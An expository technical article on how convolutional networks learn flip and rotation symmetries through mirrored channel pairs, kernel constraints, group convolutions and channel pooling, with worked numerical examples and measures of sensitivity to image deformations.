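# Symmetry and permutation structure in the learned filters of convolutional networks

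## What are channels, filters and symmetries in a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images or extracts other information from them. It passes each image through a series of layers whose numerical weights are learned from examples. Each layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers and outputs another stack. Each grid is called a channel and records where one feature occurs in the image, such as an edge at some angle in the early layers, or an eye or a wheel in the later ones. Trained networks often have several channels for flipped, rotated or recoloured versions of the same feature.

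InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, contains a clear case. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced one channel that responds to dog heads facing left and another that responds to dog heads facing right. Mirror the photograph and the two channels trade places, at least roughly: the right-facing detector now responds where the left-facing one did before, on the opposite side of the picture. A later channel takes input from both and responds to a dog's head whichever way it points. (Olah and colleagues speak of neurons. Since the network applies a neuron's weights at every position in the image, a neuron in their sense amounts to a whole channel.)

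### The convolutional layer

Write $f_k(x)$ for the stack of channels that layer $k$ produces from an image $x$. In the notation of Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, the value in output channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$[f_k(x)]_{c;i,j} = \phi\Big(b_c^k + \sum_{c'=1}^{H_{k-1}} w_{c,c'}^k \cdot p_{i,j}\big([f_{k-1}(x)]_{c'}\big)\Big).$$

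In the formula, $p_{i,j}$ takes a small square patch, often 3×3, from input channel $c'$, centred on position $(i,j)$. The filter $w_{c,c'}^k$ is a grid of weights of the same size. The dot denotes multiplying each number in the patch by the weight at the same place in the filter and adding up the products. The layer does this for each of its $H_{k-1}$ input channels, each with its own filter, and sums the results. It then adds a bias $b_c^k$, a single number that makes channel $c$ easier or harder to activate. Finally, it applies the activation function $\phi$. In most of the networks discussed here, this is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\phi(z) = \max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

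Each filter connects one input channel to one output channel, and all the filters of a layer make up its kernel. Here "filter" means a single grid, although many papers use the word for the whole set of grids that feeds one output channel. The first layer of VGG11, a standard network, uses 3 × 64 = 192 filters to turn the red, green and blue channels of a photograph into 64 channels. The second layer goes from 64 channels to 128, with 8,192 filters and 73,728 weights.

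Depth is the number of layers in a network, or the position of one layer in the series. Stride is the number of grid positions a filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position, which halves the width and height of the output. A pooling layer replaces each small block of a channel with the block's largest or average value, and typically has no weights.

The experiments keep returning to the same networks and image collections:

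- VGG networks are plain stacks of 3×3 convolutional layers with pooling layers in between. VGG11 has eight convolutional layers, followed by three layers without the grid structure.
- ResNets, or residual networks, add the input of each short block of layers to the block's output. The number in a name such as ResNet50 counts the layers with weights.
- CIFAR10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes.
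- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, around a hundred of them breeds of dog.

These networks are all at least a decade old and small by the standards of 2026. Most experiments on learned symmetry date from 2015 to 2023 and used them.

### Groups of transformations

Mirroring and turning are both transformations of an image. Mathematicians collect such transformations into a group so they can reason about them together. Doing one transformation in a group after another gives a transformation that is also in the group. Every transformation in the group has an inverse there that undoes it, and the group includes the identity, which changes nothing. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) starts from the symmetries of the pixel grid, which are the transformations that map the grid onto itself.

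The smallest interesting group has two members, the identity $e$ and the horizontal flip $h$. Flipping twice restores the image, so $hh = e$, and every combination of flips equals either $e$ or $h$. The quarter turns form a group of four: $e$, a turn $r$ by 90 degrees, $r^2$ by 180 and $r^3$ by 270. Applying $r$ and then $r^3$ completes a full circle, which equals $e$. Combining the flip with the quarter turns gives eight transformations. Shifts of the image by whole pixels also form a group, which is infinite if the grid has no edges. A 45-degree turn is harder to apply because most pixels land between grid points, so the program has to interpolate.

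### Equivariance and invariance

A layer, or a whole network, is equivariant to a group if transforming its input changes its output in a fixed, predictable way. Cohen and Welling write this as

$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the layer or network, $T_g$ applies the transformation $g$ to the image, and $T'_g$ is the corresponding change to the output. The two changes need not be of the same kind. They do have to respect the group: applying $T'_h$ twice must give back the original output, just as flipping the image twice gives back the image.

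Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ is the identity, so that $\Phi(T_g x) = \Phi(x)$. A classifier's final output should usually be invariant to flips, since flipping a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

For the hidden layers, those between the image and the final output, the relevant $T'_g$ has two parts. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, write $\tau$ for the horizontal flip and split its effect on a stack of channels into a flip of the positions within each channel and a permutation $P$ of the channels themselves:

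$$f_k(\tau x) = P\,\tau f_k(x).$$

In the dog example, $P$ swaps the left-facing and right-facing channels, while $\tau$ moves the response to the mirrored position. Two flips cancel, so applying $P$ twice must give the identity. $P$ can therefore only swap channels in pairs or leave them in place, as it would for a channel that detects something symmetric. For quarter turns, the permutation can also cycle four channels.

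But equivariance by itself is a weak property. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) point out in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* that any representation that preserves all the information in an image is trivially equivariant, because one can reconstruct the image, flip it, and compute the representation again. This procedure is a valid $T'_g$, but it doesn't explain how the representation works. Equivariance is informative only if $T'_g$ is simple, and a permutation is one of the simplest possible transformations.

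Lenc and Vedaldi also give an example of an exact permutation in image features that are designed by hand rather than learned, called histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides an image into cells and records how strongly edges run in various directions within each cell. Mirroring the image swaps the cells from left to right and, within each cell, swaps the values for mirrored directions. A quarter turn permutes the values only approximately, because most versions of HOG sort directions into nine evenly spaced bins, and a quarter turn does not map these bins onto one another.

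### Why shifts come free and flips do not

In the layer formula, the position $(i,j)$ selects the patch, but the filter $w_{c,c'}^k$ is the same at every position. This weight sharing makes a convolutional layer equivariant to shifts, whatever its weights are.

The proof takes one line. Leave out the channels and write $[f \star w](x) = \sum_y f(y)\,w(y-x)$ for the result of sliding a filter $w$ over a grid $f$, with $x$ now standing for a position. Shift the input by $t$ and rename the summation variable:

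$$\sum_y f(y-t)\,w(y-x) = \sum_y f(y)\,w\big(y-(x-t)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the old output evaluated at $x-t$, that is, shifted by $t$. The bias and ReLU act the same way at every position, so the argument still holds with them included.

For a rotation $r$ the same manipulation leaves something behind. Cohen and Welling obtain

$$[L_r f] \star w = L_r\big[f \star (L_{r^{-1}}w)\big],$$

where $L_r$ rotates a grid. Filtering the rotated image gives the rotated output of a *different* filter, the original one turned backwards. Flips behave in the same way.

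The filter (−1, +1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and so detects a step from dark to bright. For a row of five pixels with values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the output after ReLU is 1, 0, 0, 0. Shifting the step one pixel to the right moves the 1 in the output one place to the right. Mirroring the original row gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, which has a step from bright to dark. The filter's output at that step is −1, which ReLU sets to 0, so the whole output is zeros. No rearrangement of these zeros gives back the 1, so this channel alone is not equivariant to flips.

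Add a second channel with the mirrored filter (+1, −1). On the original row it produces only zeros, and on the mirrored row it produces 0, 0, 0, 1. That is the first channel's old output, flipped and sitting in the other channel. The pair is equivariant although neither member is. Cohen and Welling make the same remark about rotations: if an ordinary network happens to learn rotated copies of a filter, the stack of channels is equivariant even though the single channels are not. (Deeper layers receive inputs that themselves change places, and there the filters have to obey a more elaborate rule.)

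*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) notes that a network without weight sharing, trained on images, learns the same small edge-like patterns repeatedly at different positions. Convolution removes the need for these copies by applying the same filter at every position. But the first layer of InceptionV1 still contains many filters that differ mainly in rotation, scale or hue.

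A group convolutional network (GCNN), introduced by Cohen and Welling, has the rotated or mirrored copies of each filter built in. It stores one version of the filter and generates the others from it, so the chosen transformations permute the channels exactly. On CIFAR10, without adding flipped or shifted training images, this design lowered the test error of a 44-layer ResNet from 9.45 to 6.46 percent with almost the same number of weights. Objects in CIFAR10 are mostly upright, so the gain does not require a fully symmetric dataset.

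Cohen and Welling also tested whether a network should merge its rotated copies as early as possible. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 5.03 percent. A GCNN that merged the four rotated copies after every layer misclassified 3.21 percent, and one that kept them separate until the last convolutional layer misclassified 2.28 percent. Cohen and Welling explain that a layer cannot detect whether an eye and a snout are in the right relation to each other once earlier layers have discarded their orientations.

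Stride and pooling weaken equivariance slightly. With a stride of 2, a layer is exactly equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels. Bökman and Kahl note that flips are also affected, because such layers typically start at the left edge and, on a grid of even width, stop just short of the right edge. They therefore sample different columns of the mirrored image, so even a network with perfectly mirrored filters may respond to a flip only approximately as the formula predicts.

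### Two things called permutation symmetry

The literature uses "permutation symmetry" for two quite different facts, and the formulas look similar enough to cause confusion.

One of them is relabelling. Pick a hidden layer and reorder its channels, moving the filters and bias that produce each channel along with it. Then reorder the inputs of the next layer in the same way, so that each of its filters still reads the channel it read before. The network computes exactly what it did. The next layer merely adds up the same terms in a different order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, who credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, prove it for a simple layer with weights $W$, bias $b$, input $z$ and activation function $\sigma$. For any permutation matrix $P$,

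$$\sigma(Wz+b) = P^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wz+b) = P^{\top}\sigma(PWz+Pb).$$

The first step holds because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. The second holds because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, so reordering before or after applying $\sigma$ gives the same result. The next layer absorbs the leftover $P^{\top}$ into its weights.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) states that this permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, not only ReLU, and that a layer of $d$ units has $d!$ relabellings. The first layer of VGG11 has 64 channels, and so about $10^{89}$ relabellings. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, for which Ainsworth and colleagues quote an upper estimate of $10^{82}$. For whole networks, they count $10^{35160}$ relabellings of VGG16 and $10^{55109}$ of ResNet50.

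*Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) describes the limits of this freedom. One may reorder channels but not the positions inside a filter, and the network's inputs and outputs keep their order. Where a ResNet adds two stacks of channels, both must use the same order, so the layers that produce them can't be reordered independently. ResNet-18 has 20 convolutions but only twelve independent reorderings.

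The other fact, shown in the dog example, concerns what happens when the *image* changes and the weights stay fixed, whereas relabelling changes the weights and leaves the image alone. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry of the weights, in its strictest form, as a transformation that preserves the output for every setting of the weights and every input. Relabelling meets that standard, but the equation $f_k(\tau x) = P\,\tau f_k(x)$ does not, because for most weights no permutation $P$ satisfies it.

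The weights of a freshly initialised network are random. All $10^{89}$ relabellings of that first layer are still available, but the chance that any filter is the exact mirror image of another is practically zero. Similarly, if a trained network has a well-matched pair of dog-head channels and we set a few weights of one of them to zero, every relabelling still works perfectly, but mirroring the photograph no longer swaps the two channels cleanly. When a trained network does satisfy the equation, even approximately, this is a result of what it has learned and needs an explanation.

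If a flip permutes a layer's channels by $P$ and we relabel those channels by $Q$, the same flip permutes the relabelled channels by $QPQ^{-1}$. This permutation swaps the same pairs of channels under new numbers. Whether channel 5 is paired with channel 6 or channel 61 depends on the random start of training, so researchers have to find the permutation before they can say how well a network satisfies it.

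## How can a permutation of channels produce invariance?

When a flip swaps two channels, the layer outputs the same numbers in different places, so its output is not invariant. The network becomes invariant only when a later layer combines the two channels in a way that does not depend on their order, for instance by adding them.

### A worked example on five pixels

A small example uses a one-row image, $x=(0,1,3,0,0)$, and two filters that mirror each other, $a=(1,2,0)$ and $b=(0,2,1)$. Each filter fits on the row in three positions. In the leftmost position, $a$ covers the pixels 0, 1 and 3 and gives $1\cdot 0+2\cdot 1+0\cdot 3=2$. The other values are computed the same way.

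| | Original row | Reversed row |
|---|---|---|
| Channel $a$ | (2, 7, 3) | (0, 6, 5) |
| Channel $b$ | (5, 6, 0) | (3, 7, 2) |
| Sum of the channels at each position | (7, 13, 3) | (3, 13, 7) |
| Total of $a$ | 12 | 11 |
| Total of $b$ | 11 | 12 |
| Total of both | 23 | 23 |
| Total of $a$ minus total of $b$ | 1 | −1 |

Reversing the row swaps the values of channels $a$ and $b$ and reverses the order of values within each channel. So the pair satisfies $f(\tau x)=P\,\tau f(x)$, where $P$ swaps the two channels.

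The flip has swapped the two channels and reversed the positions. Adding the channels at each position removes the effect of the swap, but the result (7, 13, 3) is still reversed. Adding the positions within each channel removes the effect of the reversal, but the totals 12 and 11 are still swapped. Adding over both channels and all positions gives 23 before and after the flip. The maximum over both channels also stays the same, at 7, whereas the maximum in channel $a$ alone changes from 7 to 6.

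To be invariant for every image, a weighted sum of the totals must give both members of a swapped pair the same weight. A later layer that weights the two totals by 1 and −1 gets 1 for the original row and −1 for the reversed one, even though the network has both copies. For quarter turns, all four channels in a cycle need the same weight.

The totals of 12 and 11 differ because the row is too short for some placements of the filters near the edges. On a longer row with zeros at both ends, each filter's outputs would total the sum of its weights times the sum of the pixels, $3\times 4=12$, because mirroring a filter doesn't change the sum of its weights. The activation function creates a difference that does not depend on the edges. If both channels have a bias of −5 followed by ReLU, the original row produces (0, 2, 0) in $a$ and (0, 1, 0) in $b$, and reversing the row swaps these outputs.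 The two channels together then total 3 for either row, while $a$ alone totals 2 for the original row and 1 for the reversed one.

The difference between the channels, which changes sign under the flip, records the direction that the sum discards. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) build image classifiers whose features are all either unchanged by a flip or multiplied by −1, like the sum and the difference here. A layer that preserves this property can't mix the two types, so half of its weights are zero and the computer can skip half of the multiplications. But negating the input to ReLU or a similar function doesn't simply negate the output. Bökman and colleagues therefore convert the features back into pairs that swap under the flip, apply the activation function to each member, and convert the results back to sums and differences. On ImageNet, the larger networks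 of this kind, including versions of ConvNeXt (a convolutional design from 2022), matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary ones with about half the arithmetic.

### The kernel constraint for flips

The five-pixel example has a single input channel, which the flip leaves in place. In deeper layers the inputs swap as well, and the filters have to allow for it. Write $\psi$ for the kernel of a layer and $\psi\star x$ for the result of applying it to a stack of channels $x$. Suppose that flipping the image changes this stack from $x$ to $P_0\,\tau x$, where $\tau$ mirrors every channel and $P_0$ permutes the channels. The layer passes the structure on if some permutation $P_1$ of its output channels satisfies

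$$\psi\star(P_0\,\tau x)=P_1\,\tau(\psi\star x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

This turns into a condition on the weights alone in four steps:

1. Reordering the input channels has the same effect as reordering the filters that read them, so the left side equals $(\psi P_0)\star(\tau x)$.
2. Filtering a mirrored grid gives the mirrored output of the mirrored filter. The left side therefore equals $\tau\big[(\tau(\psi)P_0)\star x\big]$, where $\tau(\psi)$ is the kernel with every filter mirrored.
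3. The order of the channels and the order of the positions do not affect each other, so the right side equals $\tau\big[(P_1\psi)\star x\big]$.
4. Two kernels give the same output for every input only if they are identical. Hence $\tau(\psi)P_0=P_1\psi$.

Since $P_0$ undoes itself, multiplying by it on the right gives the form in which Bökman and Kahl state the kernel constraint:

$$\tau(\psi)=P_1\,\psi\,P_0.$$

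The constraint links the two kinds of permutation symmetry by requiring that mirroring every filter have the same effect as permuting the kernel's output and input channels. Permuting the channels relabels the kernel, so mirroring the filters of a layer that obeys the constraint produces a relabelled version of the same layer.

The derivation also applies to transformations other than flips. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) solves the constraint for a reflection across an axis at any angle by first rotating the kernel so that the axis is horizontal. *Coordinate Independent Convolutional Networks* (2021) proves that the general constraint guarantees equivariance for linear transformations of the plane. The proof follows the same steps, but uses an integral instead of the sum and adds a correction factor for transformations that change area.

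For a single filter, write $\bar c$ for the channel that trades places with $c$, or for $c$ itself if it stays where it is. The constraint then reads

$$w_{\bar c,\bar c'}=\tau(w_{c,c'}).$$

The filter between two channels must be the mirror image of the filter between their partners. Partners also need equal biases. The activation function adds no further condition, because it acts on each number separately. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that such functions are always compatible with a permutation of channels. (Whether ReLU allows anything other than permutations is a separate question, which "Must an invariant network permute its channels?" takes up.)

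What the constraint demands depends on which channels swap:

| Input channels | Output channels | Requirement on the filters | Free weights, 3×3 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | Stay in place | Each filter is its own mirror image | 6 of 9 |
| Stay in place | Swap in pairs | The two outputs read each input with mirrored filters | 9 of 18 |
| Swap in pairs | Swap in pairs | The four filters between two pairs form two mirrored couples | 18 of 36 |
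| Swap in pairs | Stay in place | The output reads the two inputs with mirrored filters | 9 of 18 |

Bökman and Kahl single out three of these combinations. The first, a layer of symmetric filters, is the simplest but also the most restrictive, because none of its channels can distinguish left from right. The second, the "lifting" convolution, builds pairs from the image in the first layer, where the red, green and blue channels keep their places under a flip. The filters $a$ and $b$ are an example. The third builds pairs from pairs in deeper layers, which preserves the pair structure.

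We can extend the example with a channel $c$ that applies the filter (2, 0) to channel $a$ and (0, 1) to channel $b$, then adds the results. From $a = (2, 7, 3)$ and $b = (5, 6, 0)$, it computes $2\cdot 2+6=10$ and $2\cdot 7+0=14$. Its partner $d$ must apply the mirrored filters, (0, 2) to $b$ and (1, 0) to $a$, which gives (14, 7). On the reversed row, $c$ gives (7, 14) and $d$ gives (14, 10), so the outputs of $c$ and $d$ are swapped and reversed, just as those of $a$ and $b$ were.

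Mirroring the filters without exchanging their inputs would not work. A channel that read $a$ with (0, 2) and $b$ with (1, 0) would give (19, 12) on the original row, which is not the reverse of what $c$ gives on the reversed row. So in deeper layers, a transformed copy must both have mirrored filters and take its inputs from the partners of the original's inputs.

A channel is invariant to flips when its input channels form mirrored pairs, it has no mirrored partner itself, and its filters for each pair are mirror images. One channel in InceptionV1, for example, responds to a dog's head facing either way. If its filter for the left-facing input channel gives most weight to positions on the left, its filter for the right-facing one must give the same weights to the matching positions on the right. When the image flips, the output moves to the mirrored position but stays in the same channel.

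### Group convolution, the exact case

An ordinary network obeys the kernel constraint only if training happens to produce the right weights. Cohen and Welling's group convolutional network obeys it by construction. Besides shifting each filter, a group convolution turns it and, if desired, mirrors it. In the first layer this gives

$$[f\star\psi](g)=\sum_{y}\sum_k f_k(y)\,\psi_k(g^{-1}y),$$

where $k$ runs over the input channels, $y$ over the pixels, and $g$ over all combinations of a shift with a quarter turn. For each turn, the values at all shifts form one map, so each filter produces four maps. With mirroring included it produces eight.

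The next layer receives values that have an orientation as well as a position, and its filters need weights for both:

$$[f\star\psi](g)=\sum_{h}\sum_k f_k(h)\,\psi_k(g^{-1}h).$$

The sum now runs over all positions and orientations $h$. To prove equivariance, Cohen and Welling transform the input by some $u$ in the group and rename the summation variable, as in the proof for shifts. With the sum over $k$ left out,

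$$\sum_h f(u^{-1}h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h)=\sum_h f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}uh)=\sum_h f(h)\,\psi\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}h\big).$$

The last expression is the old output evaluated at $u^{-1}g$, which is the old output transformed by $u$. When $u$ is a quarter turn, each of the four maps turns by 90 degrees and moves to the next place in the cycle. *FILTRA* (2021) likewise notes that, for any number $N$ of evenly spaced rotations of a filter, turning the input by one step moves every output by one place.

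The four maps must share one bias, since otherwise the threshold for a feature would depend on its orientation. For the same reason, they must share the scale and offset of batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's values during training.

The program writes out all the transformed filters, then runs an ordinary convolution with them. For quarter turns, one input feature and one output feature have four maps each, so the convolution needs sixteen filters. The program stores four of them and derives the other twelve by turning the filters and shifting their inputs around the cycle. With mirroring included, it builds 64 filters from eight stored ones. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary layer with the expanded set of filters.

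A GCNN is an ordinary convolutional network whose weights repeat in a particular pattern, so an ordinary network of the same width can represent everything a GCNN can. A trained network may come close to the same pattern even without weight tying. Bökman and Kahl built a flip-equivariant VGG11 with 4.61 million free weights, compared with 9.23 million in the ordinary version. It classified 89.9 percent of CIFAR10 images correctly, and the ordinary network classified 90.1 percent correctly.

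They suggest one possible reason why the tied network did not do better. If every channel must belong to a swapping pair, a filter that is already symmetric, such as one that detects plain green, has an identical twin, so the second channel is wasted. An ordinary network can keep one symmetric channel and use the other for something else.

An equivariant GCNN becomes invariant by combining its copies. It can take the maximum over the four orientations at each position, which leaves one map that turns with the image. A further maximum or average over positions then makes the output invariant. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) combines the copies in the last layer of a network for microscope images of tissue. This layer makes the output invariant when the network classifies an image. If the task is to mark regions in the image, the output has to turn with it, so the layer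 pools only over orientations.

### Pooling over positions and over channels

Tomasini and colleagues call these two operations spatial pooling and channel pooling. Spatial pooling combines neighbouring positions within a channel. Suppose a channel has one response of 9 and zeros elsewhere. If the image shifts by one pixel, the 9 moves to a position that held a zero. Averaging over three neighbours turns the 9 into three 3s in a row, and after the same shift, two of those three positions still hold a 3. A convolutional layer can do this without a pooling layer if all the weights within a filter are equal, so training can produce spatial pooling in a network designed without it.

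Averaging over positions cannot make a channel for vertical edges respond to horizontal ones. To respond to both, the network needs another channel with the rotated filter and a later layer that responds to either channel. Channel pooling here means any combination of different channels that makes the output less sensitive to a transformation. In principle it works for rotation, stretching and shear, provided that the network has learned filters transformed in the same way.

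A smooth deformation of an image, or diffeomorphism, generally calls for both. Describe it by the displacement $d(u,v)$ of each pixel. Near a point $(u_0,v_0)$,

$$d(u,v)\approx d(u_0,v_0)+J\begin{pmatrix}u-u_0\\ v-v_0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\ r&s\end{pmatrix}.$$

The constant term shifts the whole neighbourhood, and the matrix $J$ contains the rest. Its average diagonal entry $(p+s)/2$ measures stretching, $(r-q)/2$ measures rotation, and $(p-s)/2$ and $(q+r)/2$ measure shear. Spatial pooling handles the shift, and channel pooling handles the stretching, rotation and shear.

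How much each part matters depends on the size of the patch. Turn an image by about six degrees, or 0.1 radians, around its centre. A 3×3 patch that lies 50 pixels from the centre moves by five pixels. Within the patch, the turn displaces the outer pixels by only 0.1 to 0.15 pixels relative to the middle one. To a small filter, a gentle rotation is therefore mostly a shift. Large turns are different, and so are deep layers whose channels respond to large areas. (Shuffling a network's channels separates the two kinds of pooling in practice, as the next section describes.)

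Objects also move independently. A dog may turn its head while the sofa behind it stays still, so no single transformation of the whole image describes the change. *Coordinate Independent Convolutional Networks* shows that equivariant layers handle such cases locally. If patterns at different places turn by different amounts, the responses at each pattern's centre permute according to that pattern's rotation, as long as everything a filter covers there turns together. When a deformation varies from point to point, this holds only approximately, because the filter covers points that transform slightly differently. The error should be smaller for smaller filters.

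### From the visual cortex to channel combinations

The idea that pooling produces invariance comes from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while showing them bars and edges of light. The cells they called simple responded only if an edge had the right orientation and position. Complex cells also required a particular orientation but responded across a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least some of them. They described the scheme as tentative and warned against taking it literally.

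In the terms used here, this is spatial pooling. Tomasini and colleagues write that complex cells detect edges regardless of position *or orientation*, but Hubel and Wiesel's text contradicts them on orientation. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, a recent study of models of such cells, likewise mentions only reduced sensitivity to position. The arrangement of the cortex in columns is a closer parallel to transformed copies. Cells in one column share an orientation, and Hubel and Wiesel were sure of at least ten or twelve orientations. They also speculated that a higher-order cell could combine complex cells and recognise a form despite changes in its position or size.

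*Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016) gives a mathematical account that covers both kinds of pooling. Suppose the first layer holds rotated copies of one filter and the channel index $h$ records the angle. Each output then has a position $u$ and an angle $h$. Rotating the image by an angle $k$ moves the response at $(u,h)$ to $(r_k u,\,h+k)$, where $r_k$ rotates the position. The rotation is therefore a shift along the channel axis, and the next layer can treat it as a convolutional layer treats shifts in space, by averaging over neighbouring values of $h$.

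Averaging over all angles removes all information about orientation, while averaging over a few neighbouring angles tolerates small rotations and keeps the rough direction. The next layer can also apply filters along $h$ that respond to differences between angles, preserving information that averaging would lose. This fits Cohen and Welling's finding that merging the four rotated copies after every layer raised the error on rotated digits.

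The same two steps apply outside vision, with one layer turning a transformation into movement across channels and the next filtering along that movement. In a sound recording, channels tuned to different frequencies turn a change of pitch into a shift from channel to channel. For the deeper layers of image networks, Mallat suggests much looser transformations, such as the change from one style of chair to another. The network never computes these groups, which are a way for people to describe the result of training; training adjusts only the filters. Mallat presents the theory as a framework and does not measure how closely trained networks follow it.

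### Why real invariance is approximate

An untied network can fail to be exactly invariant because it lacks some copies of a feature. In the five-pixel example with a bias of −5, deleting channel $b$ leaves a total of 2 for the original row and 1 for the reversed one. Flips need only two copies of a feature, but combining transformations multiplies the number. Eight orientations, five sizes and two mirror images would take 80 channels for a single feature, and the first layer of VGG11 has 64 channels for all its features. Cohen and Welling raise this difficulty for their own design, since listing every transformation may be impossible if the group is large.

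Finitely many copies also leave gaps between them. Suppose the response of an edge channel falls off as $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the edge and the channel's preferred orientation, and four channels cover the half circle in steps of 45 degrees. An edge midway between two preferred orientations is 22.5 degrees from each, so the largest response drops from 1 to 0.85. With eight channels it drops only to 0.96. The sum of the four responses doesn't drop at all, since it equals 2 at every angle. Summing requires responses broad enough to overlap, and more sharply tuned channels would leave dips in the sum between the preferred orientations.

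Rotations by angles other than multiples of 90° and shifts by fractions of a pixel require interpolating between pixels, which introduces a further error. Shifting the row (0, 1, 3, 0, 0) right by half a pixel, with each new value the average of its two neighbours, gives (0, 0.5, 2, 1.5, 0). Filter $a$ now gives (1, 4.5, 5), so its peak falls from 7 to 5. With the bias of −5, the response vanishes. Tomasini and colleagues avoided this problem in an artificial task with two bright pixels by moving each one a whole pixel at a time, since interpolation would have blurred them.

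Ordinary networks are not exactly invariant to flips either, even though flips involve no intermediate angles or interpolation. Dong and colleagues explain that training on transformed images encourages a symmetry but does not enforce it, so the network learns it only approximately. The two filters in a pair can end up not quite mirroring each other. If the filter $b$ in the example were (0, 2, 0.8) instead of (0, 2, 1), the total after bias and ReLU would be 3 for the original row and 2.8 for the reversed one. Bökman and Kahl found such imperfect pairs in the first layer of a VGG11 trained on images and their mirror images.

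A stride can break the symmetry on grids of even width, even when the filters form perfectly mirrored pairs. On a row of six pixels, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3 and then 3 to 5, but never pixel 6. When the row is mirrored, the filter misses pixel 1 instead, and no choice of weights fixes this in general. On a row of seven pixels, the filter covers 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, and the mirrored row yields the same three patches.

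This happens in practice with ResNet50 on ImageNet. The standard image width of 224 pixels can be halved five times without a remainder, so every layer with a stride of 2 receives an even width. At 225 pixels, every such layer receives an odd width. Bökman and Kahl compared the two widths using an invariance error, which is the size of the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, divided by the average size of the two outputs. For networks trained with an invariance loss, which penalises this difference, the extra pixel cut the error from 0.0695 to 0.00235, a factor of about 30. Accuracy fell slightly, from 75.4 to 74.4 percent.

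Without the invariance loss, the error fell only from 0.228 to 0.162. This comparison is less controlled, because Bökman and Kahl trained the 225-pixel network themselves and took the other from a public library. But strides cannot explain the error that remains at 225 pixels, so it must come from the learned weights, in channels whose partners are missing or do not match.

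## What does shuffling the connections between channels show?

Spatial pooling and channel pooling both happen in a layer's filters, so it is hard to tell from an intact network how much each contributes to its tolerance of small image deformations. In 2022 Tomasini and colleagues tried to separate the two in trained networks. They randomly changed which channels each filter connects, left the filters themselves unchanged, and measured how this affected the tolerance.

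### Measuring sensitivity to small deformations

The measure comes from Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an image $x$, or the stack of channels at one of its layers. Write $\tilde x$ for a smoothly deformed version of the image, $x+\eta$ for a version with added noise, and $z$ for a different image. Then

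$$D=\frac{\langle\|f(\tilde x)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2\rangle},\qquad G=\frac{\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2\rangle},\qquad R=\frac{D}{G}.$$

The double bars denote the size of a difference, and the angle brackets denote an average over images and over random deformations or noise. $D$ is the sensitivity to diffeomorphisms, and $G$ is the sensitivity to noise. The noise changes every pixel at random and is scaled so that the noisy image is as far from the original as the deformed image is, measured pixel by pixel.

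Suppose the squared distance between the outputs for two unrelated photographs is typically 100. If a deformation moves the output by 2 and noise moves it by 40, then $D=0.02$, $G=0.4$ and $R=0.05$. An $R$ of 1 would mean that slightly deforming a photograph changes the network's output as much as adding noise to it.

Petrini and colleagues build the random deformations from waves. With coordinates $u$ and $v$ that run from 0 to 1 across the image, the horizontal displacement at each point is

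$$\sum_{i^2+j^2\le c^2} C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u)\,\sin(j\pi v),$$

and the vertical displacement has the same form with its own random coefficients. Each $C_{ij}$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $T/(i^2+j^2)$. The sines vanish at the edges, so the frame of the picture stays still. The cut-off $c$ limits how fine the ripples can be, and $T$ sets their strength. If $T$ is too large, the picture tears. If it is too small, the result depends mostly on how the program interpolates between pixels. Petrini and colleagues therefore chose a typical displacement of one pixel. For their main comparison on CIFAR10 they set $c=3$, which leaves only four waves in each direction. It follows from the formula that such a deformation turns a typical small neighbourhood by about four degrees.

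Before training, $R$ is close to 1 at every depth. Training usually brought it down to between 0.01 and 0.1 in ResNets and in EfficientNets, a family of compact networks from 2019. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR10, the test error $\epsilon$ (the fraction of new images that a network misclassifies) followed

$$\epsilon\approx 0.2\sqrt{R}.$$

An $R$ of 0.1 thus goes with an error of about 6 percent, and an $R$ of 0.01 with about 2 percent. The correlation between $R$ and the error, computed on logarithms, was 0.97, compared with only 0.62 for $D$ alone. The more accurate networks were also more sensitive to noise, with a correlation of 0.85 between $1/G$ and the error. Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate classifier has to change its output steeply near the boundary between two classes, which makes it react strongly to most small changes in an image, though not to deformations.

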